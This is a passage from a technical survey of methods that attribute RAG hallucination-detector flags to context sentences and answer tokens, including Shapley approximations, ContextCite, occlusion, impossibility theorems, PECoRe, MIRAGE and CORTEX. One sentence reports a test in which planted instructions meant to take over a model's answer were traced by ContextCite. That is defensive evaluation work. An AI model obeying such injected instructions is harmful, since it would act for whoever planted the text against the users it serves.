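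At $k=1$, no method can beat leave-one-out, because the drop from removing one unit is that unit's leave-one-out effect, and leave-one-out ranks the unit with the largest effect first. A comparison at $k=1$ shows how close another method comes to leave-one-out, but it can't reveal weaknesses in leave-one-out. With the two 1930 sentences, every method gets a drop of zero at $k=1$. At $k=2$, a Shapley ranking removes both sentences and the score falls by 0.3. Leave-one-out gives three units the same credit, so it picks the right pair one time in three and its expected drop is 0.1.

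A drop means little unless it is compared with a lower and an upper benchmark. The lower one is the drop from removing random units of about the same length. The upper one is the largest drop from removing any $k$ units, which takes an exhaustive search to find. The search is feasible when choosing five of ten documents (252 sets) but not when choosing five of 40 sentences (658,008 sets).

### Deletion and insertion curves

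A deletion curve extends the test to every $k$. The experimenter removes units one after another, largest credit first, and plots the score. An insertion curve starts from an empty context and restores the units in the same order. The two curves favour different things, as the duplicated 1930 sentences show:

| Ranking | Scores as units are deleted | Scores as units are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
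| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 |

The deletion curve falls early only if the ranking puts both copies at the top. The insertion curve is already perfect once one copy is near the top, so it doesn't reveal the error in the middle row. When two pieces of evidence support the answer only in combination, deleting either one destroys the support, so only the insertion curve shows whether the method found both. Plotting both curves is therefore worthwhile.

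*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares deletion and insertion curves in attribution order with those in random order for each of 30 sales series, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. Attribution order was better on both curves with all five random seeds ($p<0.001$ for deletion and $p<0.01$ for insertion), but individual series could differ substantially from the average. Similarly, a method that beats random removal on average may still give a useless ranking for an individual hallucination flag.

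The ranking for a flag should use signed credits. Sorting by absolute size mixes text that raises the flag score with text that lowers it, and their effects can cancel when both are deleted. The end of a deletion curve should also get less weight, because a detector may behave oddly when the context is almost empty.

### Predicting the scores of random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the credits at once. The experimenter draws new random subsets of the context, predicts each subset's score by adding up the credits of the units present, and measures how well the predictions rank the real scores:

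$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{F(v_j)\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_{ji}\big\}\Big).$$

Here $v_{ji}$ is 1 if subset $j$ contains unit $i$, $w_i$ is the unit's credit, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. Over all eight subsets of the bridge context, the Shapley credits of 0.15, 0.15 and 0 have an LDS of 0.82. The LDS is below 1 because the credits predict a higher score for two copies than for one, while the real scores are equal. Occlusion's three zero credits predict the same score for every subset, so they don't rank the subsets.

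LDS depends only on rank order, so multiplying every credit by ten leaves it unchanged. A developer who wants to know whether a deletion would clear a flag also needs the size of the predicted change, so it helps to report the typical error between predicted and actual scores. Those predictions must include the surrogate's intercept. The test subsets must be new, since a regression can match the runs used to fit it and still predict others badly.

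The choice of test subsets can favour one method. Uniformly sampled subsets favour ContextCite, which is fitted to such subsets, over occlusion, which uses only single removals. Test subsets with one to three missing units are fairer if the goal is to predict the effect of small edits.

### Agreement between runs, methods and people

A sampling method should give similar credits when repeated with new subsets. This similarity can be measured with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 when every pair of units is in the same order. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses it to compare approximate credits for retrieved sources with exact Shapley values, and repeats the whole experiment three times because answer generation and scoring by a language model both vary between runs.

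Repeatability is necessary, but it doesn't show that credits are correct. Occlusion returns exactly the same three zeros for the bridge example every time.

Agreement between different methods is weak evidence too. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined attributions to internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Three attribution methods, one based on Shapley values and two on gradients, had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the measured size of each feature's effect were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the effect's direction. Part of this gap may come from comparing two models, because the attributions explained a small classifier that reads GPT-2's features, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own word predictions.

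*MaxShapley* also compares the top-ranked sources with sources that people marked as relevant. This tests corroboration rather than faithfulness, because a generation attribution would score lower for correctly identifying an irrelevant passage that caused the answering model's error.

### ContextCite and MExGen against the alternatives

The largest comparison here is the one by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They attributed individual sentences of answers that Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote for up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about one Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). The alternatives to ContextCite were:

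- leave-one-out;
- attention weights, summed over all the model's heads and layers;
- the size of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each source's tokens;
- the similarity in meaning between each source and the statement.

The ContextCite evaluation used the top-$k$ drop for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5, and LDS. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives across the datasets and both models, and 64 to 256 runs could improve it further. At $k=1$, ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer can't assume that attention weights will work on a new model.

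Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated perturbation methods on summarisation and question answering, using both automated tests and human judges. They report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful to the output than the available alternatives, including explanations a language model generated for its own answers. The automated tests are stronger evidence of faithfulness than the human ratings, because people can judge whether a highlighted sentence looks like a sensible explanation but can't see whether the model used it.

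### Shapley approximations for retrieved documents

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on problems small enough to compute exact Shapley values. The comparison used 100 questions from each of two datasets, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Natural Questions (searches answered from Wikipedia). Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one unrelated. The score was the log-probability of the model's original answer. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

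Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact values on both datasets, and ContextCite was a close second. Most methods found the most important document more than 80% of the time.

In a harder test, each method had to find the $k$ documents that lower the answer's log-probability most when removed together. Nematov and colleagues found the true set by exhaustive search and measured what share of it appeared in each method's top $k$. The table averages their Natural Questions results over the three models.

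| Method | Runs | $k=2$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling (TMC-Shapley) | 32 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Permutation sampling (TMC-Shapley) | 100 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Beta Shapley | 100 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
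| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At $k=5$, leave-one-out is only a little better than choosing documents at random. The comparison is slightly uneven because leave-one-out used a third as many runs as the sampling methods that used the fewest, but it can't make use of extra runs. The two regression methods gained most of their accuracy by 64 runs, when Kernel SHAP averaged about 0.75 and ContextCite about 0.74 over all values of $k$.

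Even exact Shapley values missed nearly a quarter of the right documents, because they average over all subsets while this test concerns one particular removal. ContextCite's slight lead over the exact values at $k=2$ is further evidence that a closer approximation to Shapley values isn't necessarily more useful.

Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about invented places and people, so that the models had to rely on the documents. When two documents held the same fact, the one placed first got more credit, and swapping them swapped the credits. They call this a position bias, but in their published example the model took its wording from whichever duplicate came first. It wrote "touching elbows" when document A came first and "the elbow-touch greeting" when document B did. The document whose words the model copied does raise the probability of those words more. At least in this example,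 the bias appears to be in the answering model, and the attribution scores accurately reflect it.

A similar doubt applies to their questions that need two documents. One document names the most popular actor on a planet, and the other gives that actor's salary. Every method gave the salary document much more credit, which Nematov and colleagues consider a failure because the answer logically needs both. But the salary document also contains the actor's name, so it makes most of the answer's words likely by itself. A faithful attribution identifies the text the model responds to, which can differ from the text a reader would need to work out the answer.

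### Testing the methods on real flags

All three comparisons test explanations of a language model's own answer, not of a detector's flag. The methods can also be applied to flags, but their accuracy depends on how the units interact, which may be different for a detector. The log-probability of a long answer adds up small contributions from many words, whereas a detector's score may stay near its maximum until the last contradicting sentence is removed.

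It takes a modest amount of computation to check this on one's own detector:

1. Collect a few dozen flags that a person has confirmed by reading the answer against its context.
2. Attribute each flag with every candidate method, giving them similar numbers of runs.
3. Score 50 new subsets per flag, some with one to three units missing and some with about half missing.
4. Compare the predicted scores with the real ones, by rank and by size.
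5. Remove each method's top few units and compare the drop with that from random text of the same length.

Step 3 takes 2,000 runs for 40 flags, and the same runs can be used for every method. Flags for baseless information should go in a separate group, because the context may contain nothing that raises the score. On those flags, the top-$k$ drop is close to zero whether the method is good or bad.

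### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at questions people often use them to answer. The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs:

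$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

An example with one feature shows the main idea. Here, completeness alone fixes the credit as $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Suppose $x$ is 0.1 and the baseline covers all values from −1 to 1. One model rises around 0.1 and another falls. We can shift their averages by changing the models only far from 0.1, until both have a credit of zero. Both models still behave as before near 0.1, but the credit can't show which one rises there and which one falls.

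Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and any pair of local behaviours. For any rule that uses only the credit to decide between the two behaviours,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the rule's worst-case rate of recognising one behaviour and specificity its worst-case rate of recognising the other. Tossing a coin achieves equality. The result needs a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which ordinary neural networks are, and some baseline inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest.

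A worst-case theorem might have little bearing on trained models, so the paper also includes experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. The experiments tested how well each attribution method could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley-based credits and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

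The theorems don't apply directly to deleting text, because they assume features that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, and a context unit is only present or absent. They also don't cover occlusion, LIME or ContextCite, whose credits needn't add up to the total change. But deletions can lead to the same kind of mistake. For example, each 1930 sentence has a Shapley value of 0.15, yet removing it does nothing. The theorems apply more closely to replacing a word, which has thousands of possible substitutes.

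Direct testing still works. Bilodeau and colleagues show that evaluating the model enough times near the input can answer a precisely stated question. In their example with ten continuous features, this takes about 20,000 evaluations. Text deletion is far easier to test, because checking whether the flag would clear without sentence 7 takes one run. Occlusion repeats this test for every sentence. It therefore helps to decide on the question before choosing a method, and to confirm any important Shapley credit by deleting the text that received it.

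*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a result it describes as bleaker. With just one group of correlated features, credits for separate features can't represent some very simple functions. The paper also proves a positive result for credits given to groups, which supports grouping repeated sentences, such as the two 1930 sentences, before attributing.

### Checking the evaluation with minimal pairs

A low score on a faithfulness test may mean that the attribution is wrong or that the test is flawed. Xie and Al-Moubayed distinguished these cases with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ by one known edit. They deleted the only emotional word from a film-review sentence, or added an emotional clause to a neutral one, so they knew what had caused any change in sentiment.

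They then made three checks in a fixed order:

1. Does the model's output move in the expected direction? If it doesn't, the pair can't test an attribution.
2. Do the credits pick out the internal features whose activity changed?
3. Do the credits correlate with the effect of switching each feature off?

| Edit | Output moved as expected | Changed features found (AUROC) | Correlation with effects |
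|---|---|---|---|
| Clause added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.54 |
| Word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.25 |

The figures are for Shapley credits computed on individual sentences. After additions, the method found the changed features fairly well, so the test can detect a good attribution. After deletions, it did hardly better than chance, even though the model's output reflected the change slightly more often than after additions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. They conclude that failing to find an important feature by switching features off is poor evidence that none matters.

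Their protocol also exposed two easy mistakes. Using the unedited sentence as the baseline for the Shapley values makes the credits proportional to the change by construction, so the test is too easy. They used a fixed baseline from the training data instead. Comparing against the unchanged features with the largest average credits makes the test nearly impossible to pass, so they chose the comparison features at random.

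This experiment covered one layer of one small model, so its figures don't apply to RAG, but a developer can use the same design to test flag attribution. The developer takes a grounded answer that the detector doesn't flag and adds a sentence to the context contradicting one of the answer's claims. If the flag score rises, the attribution method should give the added sentence the largest positive credit. If the score doesn't rise, the detector missed the contradiction and the developer should drop the pair.

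The reverse edit removes the only sentence that supports the claim. The flag score should also rise, but attribution can't assign a score to the missing sentence that caused it. Flags on baseless information usually have this kind of cause. A test set should include both edits, because a method that always highlights some sentence with confidence will look good if it is tested only on insertions, even though its highlights are misleading after a deletion.

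Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a related test with planted instructions meant to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but an instruction that overrides the whole answer has a much stronger influence than a single contradicting date.

### The cost for a 40-sentence context

The table assumes 40 sentences of 25 tokens each. It leaves out the question and answer, which every run also has to process.

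| Method | Runs | Context tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite with 32 subsets | 32 | about 16,000 |
| Occlusion | 41 | 40,000 |
| Linear fit to 200 uniform subsets | 200 | about 100,000 |
| C-LIME, ten runs per sentence | 400 | about 380,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 50 orders | 1,952 | about 980,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion | about 550 trillion |

At 1,000 runs per second, computing the exact Shapley values would take about 35 years. Uniform sampling takes less computation than the same number of runs on the full context, since each run contains only about half of it.

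For sampling, the developer chooses the budget, and theory is of limited help in choosing it. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for permutation sampling. If scores lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sampling error of every one of the $n$ credits is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

after $M$ random orders. For 40 sentences, probabilities as scores and $\delta=0.05$, 50 orders guarantee an error of at most 0.54, which is useless. Guaranteeing 0.05 would take about 5,900 orders, or 230,000 runs. The bound has to hold for the worst possible scoring function, and real errors are usually far smaller, like the standard error of about 0.02 in the bridge example. It is more practical to start with about 200 runs, repeat with new subsets and stop when the top units no longer change.

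### Geodesia's two methods for explaining flags

At least one commercial product, Geodesia's detector for language-model output, offers both kinds of method for explaining a flag. *Causal Explainability*, a page of its documentation, describes how to request an attribution. The program perturbs the context, keeps the answer fixed and rescores the answer with Geodesia's own detection model, so it needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. The figures below are the vendor's own.

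| | Occlusion | "MuPAX" |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | removes one segment at a time | scores random subsets and fits a linear surrogate |
| Stated time per response | about 3 to 8 seconds | about 0.4 to 2 seconds |
| Default number of samples | not applicable | 200 |
| Recommended for | short inputs | longer inputs and more reliable results |

The faster time for 200 random subsets is surprising, because occlusion needs only 41 runs for 40 segments. Geodesia says its sampling method scores subsets in batches, so the difference probably comes more from the software than from the methods. A second Geodesia page, *Explainability API*, gives about 50 milliseconds for an occlusion method that masks single prompt tokens through a different interface. A developer would have to time both sampling and occlusion on their own hardware.

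The default length limits matter more. The attribution uses at most 2,400 characters of context and prompt combined, and Geodesia says longer inputs are "truncated from the beginning". At about four characters per token, that is roughly 600 tokens, or 24 of the 40 sentences above. Each scoring run also has a default limit of 512 tokens. Text beyond these limits can't get any credit, however much it affected the original flag. Both limits are adjustable. A developer with long contexts should raise them, then check that the attribution's starting score equals the score that triggered the flag.

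The name "MuPAX" is also confusing. The method in the MUPAX paper by Dentamaro and colleagues averages the masked inputs with the lowest errors and fits no surrogate. Geodesia instead describes a linear surrogate fitted by Kernel SHAP, but its settings include an acceptance threshold with a default of 0.2, and its results list how many samples the program accepted. Both resemble the paper's procedure. However, the sample output shows 187 of 200 samples accepted, whereas a cutoff at the 20th percentile would accept about 40. The documentation therefore doesn't make clear what the credits mean, and the paper's results can't be used as evidence that they are reliable.

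Neither page reports a validation of the attributions. Geodesia calls the sampling method "statistically robust" without giving a top-$k$ drop, an LDS or a comparison with random removal. One worked example also conflicts with the procedure described on the same page, in which attribution covers the context when one is supplied. The example lists "1885" as the token most responsible for a flag, but that date occurs only in the answer. Developers who want to rely on the product should run the tests above on it first.

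### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on the number of units, whether the context repeats its evidence, and how many runs are feasible. If the effects of removing each unit alone add up to much less than the effect of removing the whole context, this suggests that the evidence is repeated. With any method, the last step is to delete the top-ranked unit or group and confirm that the score changes as predicted.

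| Context | Repeated evidence | Affordable runs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8 chunks | any | up to 256 | score every subset, then read off Shapley values, single removals and pairs |
| about 10 chunks | any | 64 to 100 | Kernel SHAP or ContextCite |
| up to 40 sentences | little | about 40 | occlusion |
| up to 40 sentences | a lot | about 40 | group sentences that state the same fact, then occlusion on the groups |
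| up to 40 sentences | unknown | 200 or more | linear fit to uniform subsets, repeated once with new subsets |
| 100 sentences or more | little | 32 to 100 | ContextCite |
| 100 sentences or more | a lot | 100 to 300 | group repeated facts across chunks, attribute the groups and chunks, then split only the top few |
| any length, to decide whether to drop one passage | any | 2 | remove that passage and score again |

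## Locating the answer tokens at fault and linking them to the context

Removing context shows which passages a flag depends on, but not which words of the answer set it off. To find those words, a developer keeps the context fixed and changes the answer. Let $F(c,a)$ be the flag score of answer $a$ under context $c$, and let $a_{t\to r}$ be the same answer with the piece $t$ replaced by $r$. The effect of the change is

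$$e_{t\to r} = F(c,a) - F(c,a_{t\to r}).$$

Deletion is the case where $r$ is empty.

Span detectors such as LettuceDetect already partly locate the answer tokens at fault, because they give each token its own probability. Deleting the token with the highest probability lowers the answer's maximum largely because that probability is no longer counted, so the deletion adds little information. Entailment models and judges return one number for a whole sentence or answer, so changing the answer is often the only way to find the words that triggered the flag.

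### Why deleting answer words misleads

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that rates ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It 's a masterpiece." leaves "It 's a .", and the rating turns negative. Deleting any other word would do the same if it broke the grammar, and in a negative review no deletion would change the rating. The credit that occlusion gives each word would then depend on the classifier's response to broken grammar rather than on the word's sentiment.

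Deleting answer tokens can fail to show which one caused a flag. If an answer contains "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1885" and we delete only the year, the sentence ends at "built in". An entailment model may give this fragment a low support score, so the flag remains and the test doesn't identify the year as the cause, even if it is the error. Deleting "in 1885" leaves a grammatical sentence and will probably clear the flag, but it also removes the whole claim about the date, so the result doesn't show what was wrong with that claim.

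### Substituting a plausible alternative

Harbecke and Alt's remedy is to fill the gap with words from a language model and average the results:

$$F(c, a_{\setminus t}) \approx \sum_{r} p_{LM}(r \mid a_{\setminus t})\,F(c, a_{t\to r}).$$

Here $a_{\setminus t}$ is the answer with a gap at $t$, and $p_{LM}$ is the probability the language model gives to each filler. The original method classifies a single text, so $c$ is added here for RAG. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi et al., 2020) proposes the same kind of averaging for sentiment and entailment models.

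In one of Harbecke and Alt's examples, a classifier correctly rates "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" makes little difference, because "condescending" is still there. Replacing it with "old" or "cold" also leaves the negative probability near 1, but "warm" or "wonderful" lowers it below 0.001. Averaging over such replacements gives "forced" much more credit than deletion does.

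The two methods often disagree. For each sentence, Harbecke and Alt computed the correlation between the credits the two methods gave its words. The average correlation was 0.60 on an entailment task, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judgements of grammar. These figures don't show which method is right. Replacement words did badly in a test by Hase and colleagues, but that test removed at least a fifth of a text at random, a much larger change than replacing one phrase.

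According to *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), language models can also supply fillers that make no sense for the task. In "built in ___", "Paris" and "iron" are both grammatical, but either one replaces the claim about the date with a different claim. The replacement therefore needs to be the same type as the original, such as a name for a name or a year for a year. *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses substitutions of this kind to make false versions of a statement, such as changing the year the Second World War ended from 1945 to 1944 or the number of chambers in the heart from four to three.

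Even with the right type of filler, averaging works poorly for numbers, because most alternatives to a wrong number are also wrong. Suppose a detector scores any unsupported year 0.95 and any supported year 0.05, and 10% of the fillers are supported years. The average score is 0.86, so the wrong year's effect is only 0.09. Harbecke and Alt also propose measuring a position's sensitivity by the standard deviation of the scores, which would be 0.27 here and easier to notice.

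For a single flag, it is simpler to choose two substitutes by hand, one value that the context supports and another that it doesn't.

| Score with the supported value | Score with the other unsupported value | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | stays high | the flag depends on whether the value matches the context |
| falls | falls | the flag depends on the original wording, whatever the context contains |
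| stays high | stays high | the error is elsewhere in the answer, or the detector takes no account of this value |

More than one substitution can clear the same flag. In the ultrasound example, the answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Changing "best" to "good" would make the answer grounded, and so would changing the range to 24 to 30 weeks. The mismatch is between the two phrases, so calling either one the faulty token is arbitrary. For baseless information, the context often has no supported value to substitute. If it contains nothing about payment, the practical edit is to delete the whole clause about credit cards, leaving a complete sentence.

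### Changing a whole word at once

Tokenisers often split names and numbers. If a tokeniser splits "1885" into "188" and "5", replacing the second token with "9" gives 1889 and may clear the flag, while replacing the first with "190" gives 1905 and doesn't. This test would attribute the flag entirely to the "5", and a tokeniser that split the year differently would give a different result. Deleting a token can also turn a name into another word, as when "Eiffel" is split into "E", "iff" and "el" and deleting the middle token leaves "Eel".

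It is safer to replace the whole word or phrase in the answer text and let each model tokenise the new version. The replacement can then have a different number of words, which matters when the supported alternative to "in 1885" is "between 1887 and 1889".

Token scores also need converting back into words. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for mathematical solutions that also works for RAG. It keeps every token that scores above a threshold, joins neighbouring ones into spans, and maps each span to the characters it covers. To convert marked fragments into token labels, it counts a token as hallucinated if its text overlaps a fragment at all. A language model that marks fragments may paraphrase them, so Min and colleagues had another model revise each fragment until it matched the answer's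 exact text. This recovered 98.1% of the fragments on average.

### The Eiffel Tower example

An example in Geodesia's documentation shows why it matters whether an experimenter changes the context or the answer. The context is "The Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889", and the answer is "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1885". According to the documentation, the attribution will show "1885" as the token most responsible for the flag.

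But the documented procedure applies only to the context here, so it can return pieces of the context, such as "1887" or "constructed", but can't assign credit to 1885, however many samples it takes. If the units are whole sentences, the context has only one unit, so 200 random subsets would contain just two different contexts, the full one and the empty one.

Geodesia explains the result by noting that removing the date from the answer, or the dates from the document, changes the score most. These two edits can affect the score differently.

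| Edit | How the answer now relates to the context | Flag score from a good detector |
|---|---|---|
| none | contradicts it | high |
| remove the dates from the context | unsupported | still high, perhaps a little lower or higher |
| change the context's dates to 1885 | supported | low |
| change the answer's date to "between 1887 and 1889" | supported | low |
| change the answer's date to 1884 | contradicts it | high |
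| remove "in 1885" from the answer | supported, but with no date | low |

The effect of removing the dates from the context depends on how the detector computes its score. Many entailment models output separate probabilities for support, contradiction and neither. If the flag score is the probability of contradiction, removing the dates should lower it sharply. If the score is one minus the probability of support, it should stay high, because the context doesn't support 1885 with or without the dates. It could even rise, for example if 1887 had increased the probability of support by being close to 1885. The detector may therefore have used the dates even if removing them barely changes the score or raises it.

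Substitutions in the answer are easier to interpret. If the score falls when the answer's date is replaced with "between 1887 and 1889" but stays high when it is replaced with 1884, the flag depends on the mismatch between the answer's date and the context. The documentation describes this result, but only a program that changes the answer can produce it.

### A grid of context units and answer tokens

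To connect the two sides, an experimenter can measure the effect of each context unit on each answer token. For generation attribution, the entry for unit $i$ and token $t$ is

$$G_{it} = \log p(y_t \mid c, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid c \setminus i, q, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before it. For flag attribution, the log-odds that a span detector gives to token $t$ take the place of the log-probability. Each run scores every answer token, so ordinary occlusion fills the whole grid. For 40 sentences and 100 answer tokens, 41 runs give 4,000 entries.

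The invented grid below extends the Eiffel Tower example. The context now has three sentences: the construction dates, a statement that Eiffel presented the plans in 1885, and the height. The answer is "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1885 and is 330 metres tall". For simplicity, each year and number is one token.

| Context sentence | Log-probability of "built" | Log-probability of "1885" | Log-probability of "330" | Flag log-odds of "1885" |
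|---|---|---|---|---|
| construction, 1887 to 1889 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| plans, 1885 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| height, 330 metres | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

A column shows which context units affect one answer token. The sentence about the plans makes "1885" much more likely, which is consistent with the model attaching the year to the wrong event. In the detector's column for the same token, however, the construction dates raise the hallucination score, and the sentence about the plans lowers it slightly.

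A row shows which parts of the answer one context unit affects. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so adding up a row gives the unit's effect on the whole answer. The construction sentence's row sums to only −0.1 over these tokens because its positive effect on "built" almost cancels its negative effect on "1885", so an attribution for the whole answer would have ranked the sentence as nearly irrelevant. Duplicated evidence causes the same problem for columns as for any occlusion result. Sampling subsets helps here too, using the same runs to fit a separate regression for each token.

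The "causal" mode in Geodesia's *Explainability API* computes one column of a similar grid. It picks the answer token with the highest attribution score and looks for the prompt tokens that influenced it. In the sample output, that answer token is "1889", and the prompt word "built" has a raw importance of 0.61 and a normalised importance of 0.83. The normalised values are relative to the largest effect in the graph, so the strongest link always gets 1 or −1, even if every effect is tiny. The raw values are better for judging whether any link matters.

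### PECoRe and MIRAGE

Most entries in a large grid are of little interest, since words like "the" and "is" seldom depend on a particular passage. PECoRe, the method of Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore finds the context-sensitive output tokens before looking for their sources:

1. Generate the output with the context.
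2. Score the same output without the context, and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token.
3. Keep the tokens with unusually large changes.
4. For each of these tokens, find the context words that led the model to choose it over the token it would have chosen without context.

Step 2 uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities,

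$$m_t = \sum_{v} P_t(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{P_t(v \mid c)}{P_t(v \mid \varnothing)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. In tests on 650 English-to-French translations, with human labels for the words that needed context, KL divergence did as well as or better than measures based only on the chosen token's probability. It can also be large when the chosen token's probability hasn't changed, because it counts changes among tokens that the model didn't choose. Step 3 keeps tokens more than one standard deviation above the average for the text.

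Step 4 uses gradients instead of removals. For each context token, it computes how strongly a small change to the token's vector would affect the difference in probability between the chosen token and its alternative. The size of this gradient has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the context token favoured or opposed the chosen token.

A translation model gave a sports score of 26-00 as "26:00", although it would have written "26" without context. PECoRe traced the error to a kick-off time of 10:00 in the previous sentence. In another case, the model used the French feminine "they" for a king and a princess, and PECoRe linked the pronoun to "market women" in the sentence before. Both errors came from irrelevant context that a check for supporting evidence wouldn't find. PECoRe generally did worse when it had to find the context-sensitive tokens itself than when Sarti and colleagues supplied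 them from human labels.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, which adapts PECoRe to RAG. For each context-sensitive answer token, MIRAGE keeps the context tokens with the largest gradients, usually the top 5%, and looks up which document each one belongs to. Each answer sentence then cites every document linked to any of its context-sensitive tokens. The method takes two forward passes plus one backward pass for each context-sensitive token, and it needs the weights of the model that wrote the answer.

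In a test on short answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched human judgements of whether a document supported the answer 83.4% of the time. This rose to 86.7% when Qi and colleagues used 142 labelled examples to set its threshold. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model reached 84.2% with machine translation into English and 68.0% without translation. The test included only 1,144 of the 4,720 available examples, those whose answers the answering model reproduced when given all the documents.

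For longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with those the answering model wrote itself. With MIRAGE, F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B, where precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2. An entailment model judged the citations, so these scores measure whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer.

That entailment model also made mistakes. One answer claimed that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, while the retrieved document described using the code to stop the siren after an accidental alarm. The entailment model accepted the document as support, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. That interpretation is doubtful because MIRAGE measures influence, and a misread document still influences the answer.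 MIRAGE may have cited nothing because the answering model wrote the sentence from memory, or because the sentence's tokens fell just below the threshold.

When the goal is to explain a hallucination flag, the filter in step 3 can discard the flagged tokens. Removing the context changes the model's predictions little for a claim that comes from its memory, so PECoRe and MIRAGE may never select that claim. It is better to start from the tokens the detector flagged and search for sources for each one. The KL divergence is still useful as a separate measure of whether the context affected those tokens.

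### CORTEX

*CORTEX* uses the same comparison, with and without documents, to detect the hallucinated tokens themselves. A stand-in model scores the finished answer both ways, and the program subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other for each answer token:

$$\Delta h_t = h_t^{\text{docs}} - h_t^{\text{no docs}}.$$

A grounded token should show a larger and more consistent change than a hallucinated one.

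But grounded tokens can also change very little when earlier words of the answer already hold the evidence. If an answer says that the tower went up between 1887 and 1889 and adds that the work took "two years", the model can work out "two" from the dates without the documents. *CORTEX* corrects for such indirect influence by averaging the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{tj}$ that token $t$ gives to each earlier token $j$, and subtracting the result:

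$$r_t = \Delta h_t - \sum_{j<t} \alpha_{tj}\,\Delta h_j.$$

If "two" barely changed but depends on dates that changed a lot, $r_t$ is large. If neither the token nor the words it depends on changed, $r_t$ is close to zero. A small neural network, trained on answers with token-level labels, takes $\Delta h_t$ and $r_t$ and outputs a hallucination score.

The last step smooths the scores, because annotators mark continuous spans and the raw scores jump from token to token. It assumes that adjacent tokens have the same label with probability 0.993, then computes the probability of each token's label given all the raw scores.

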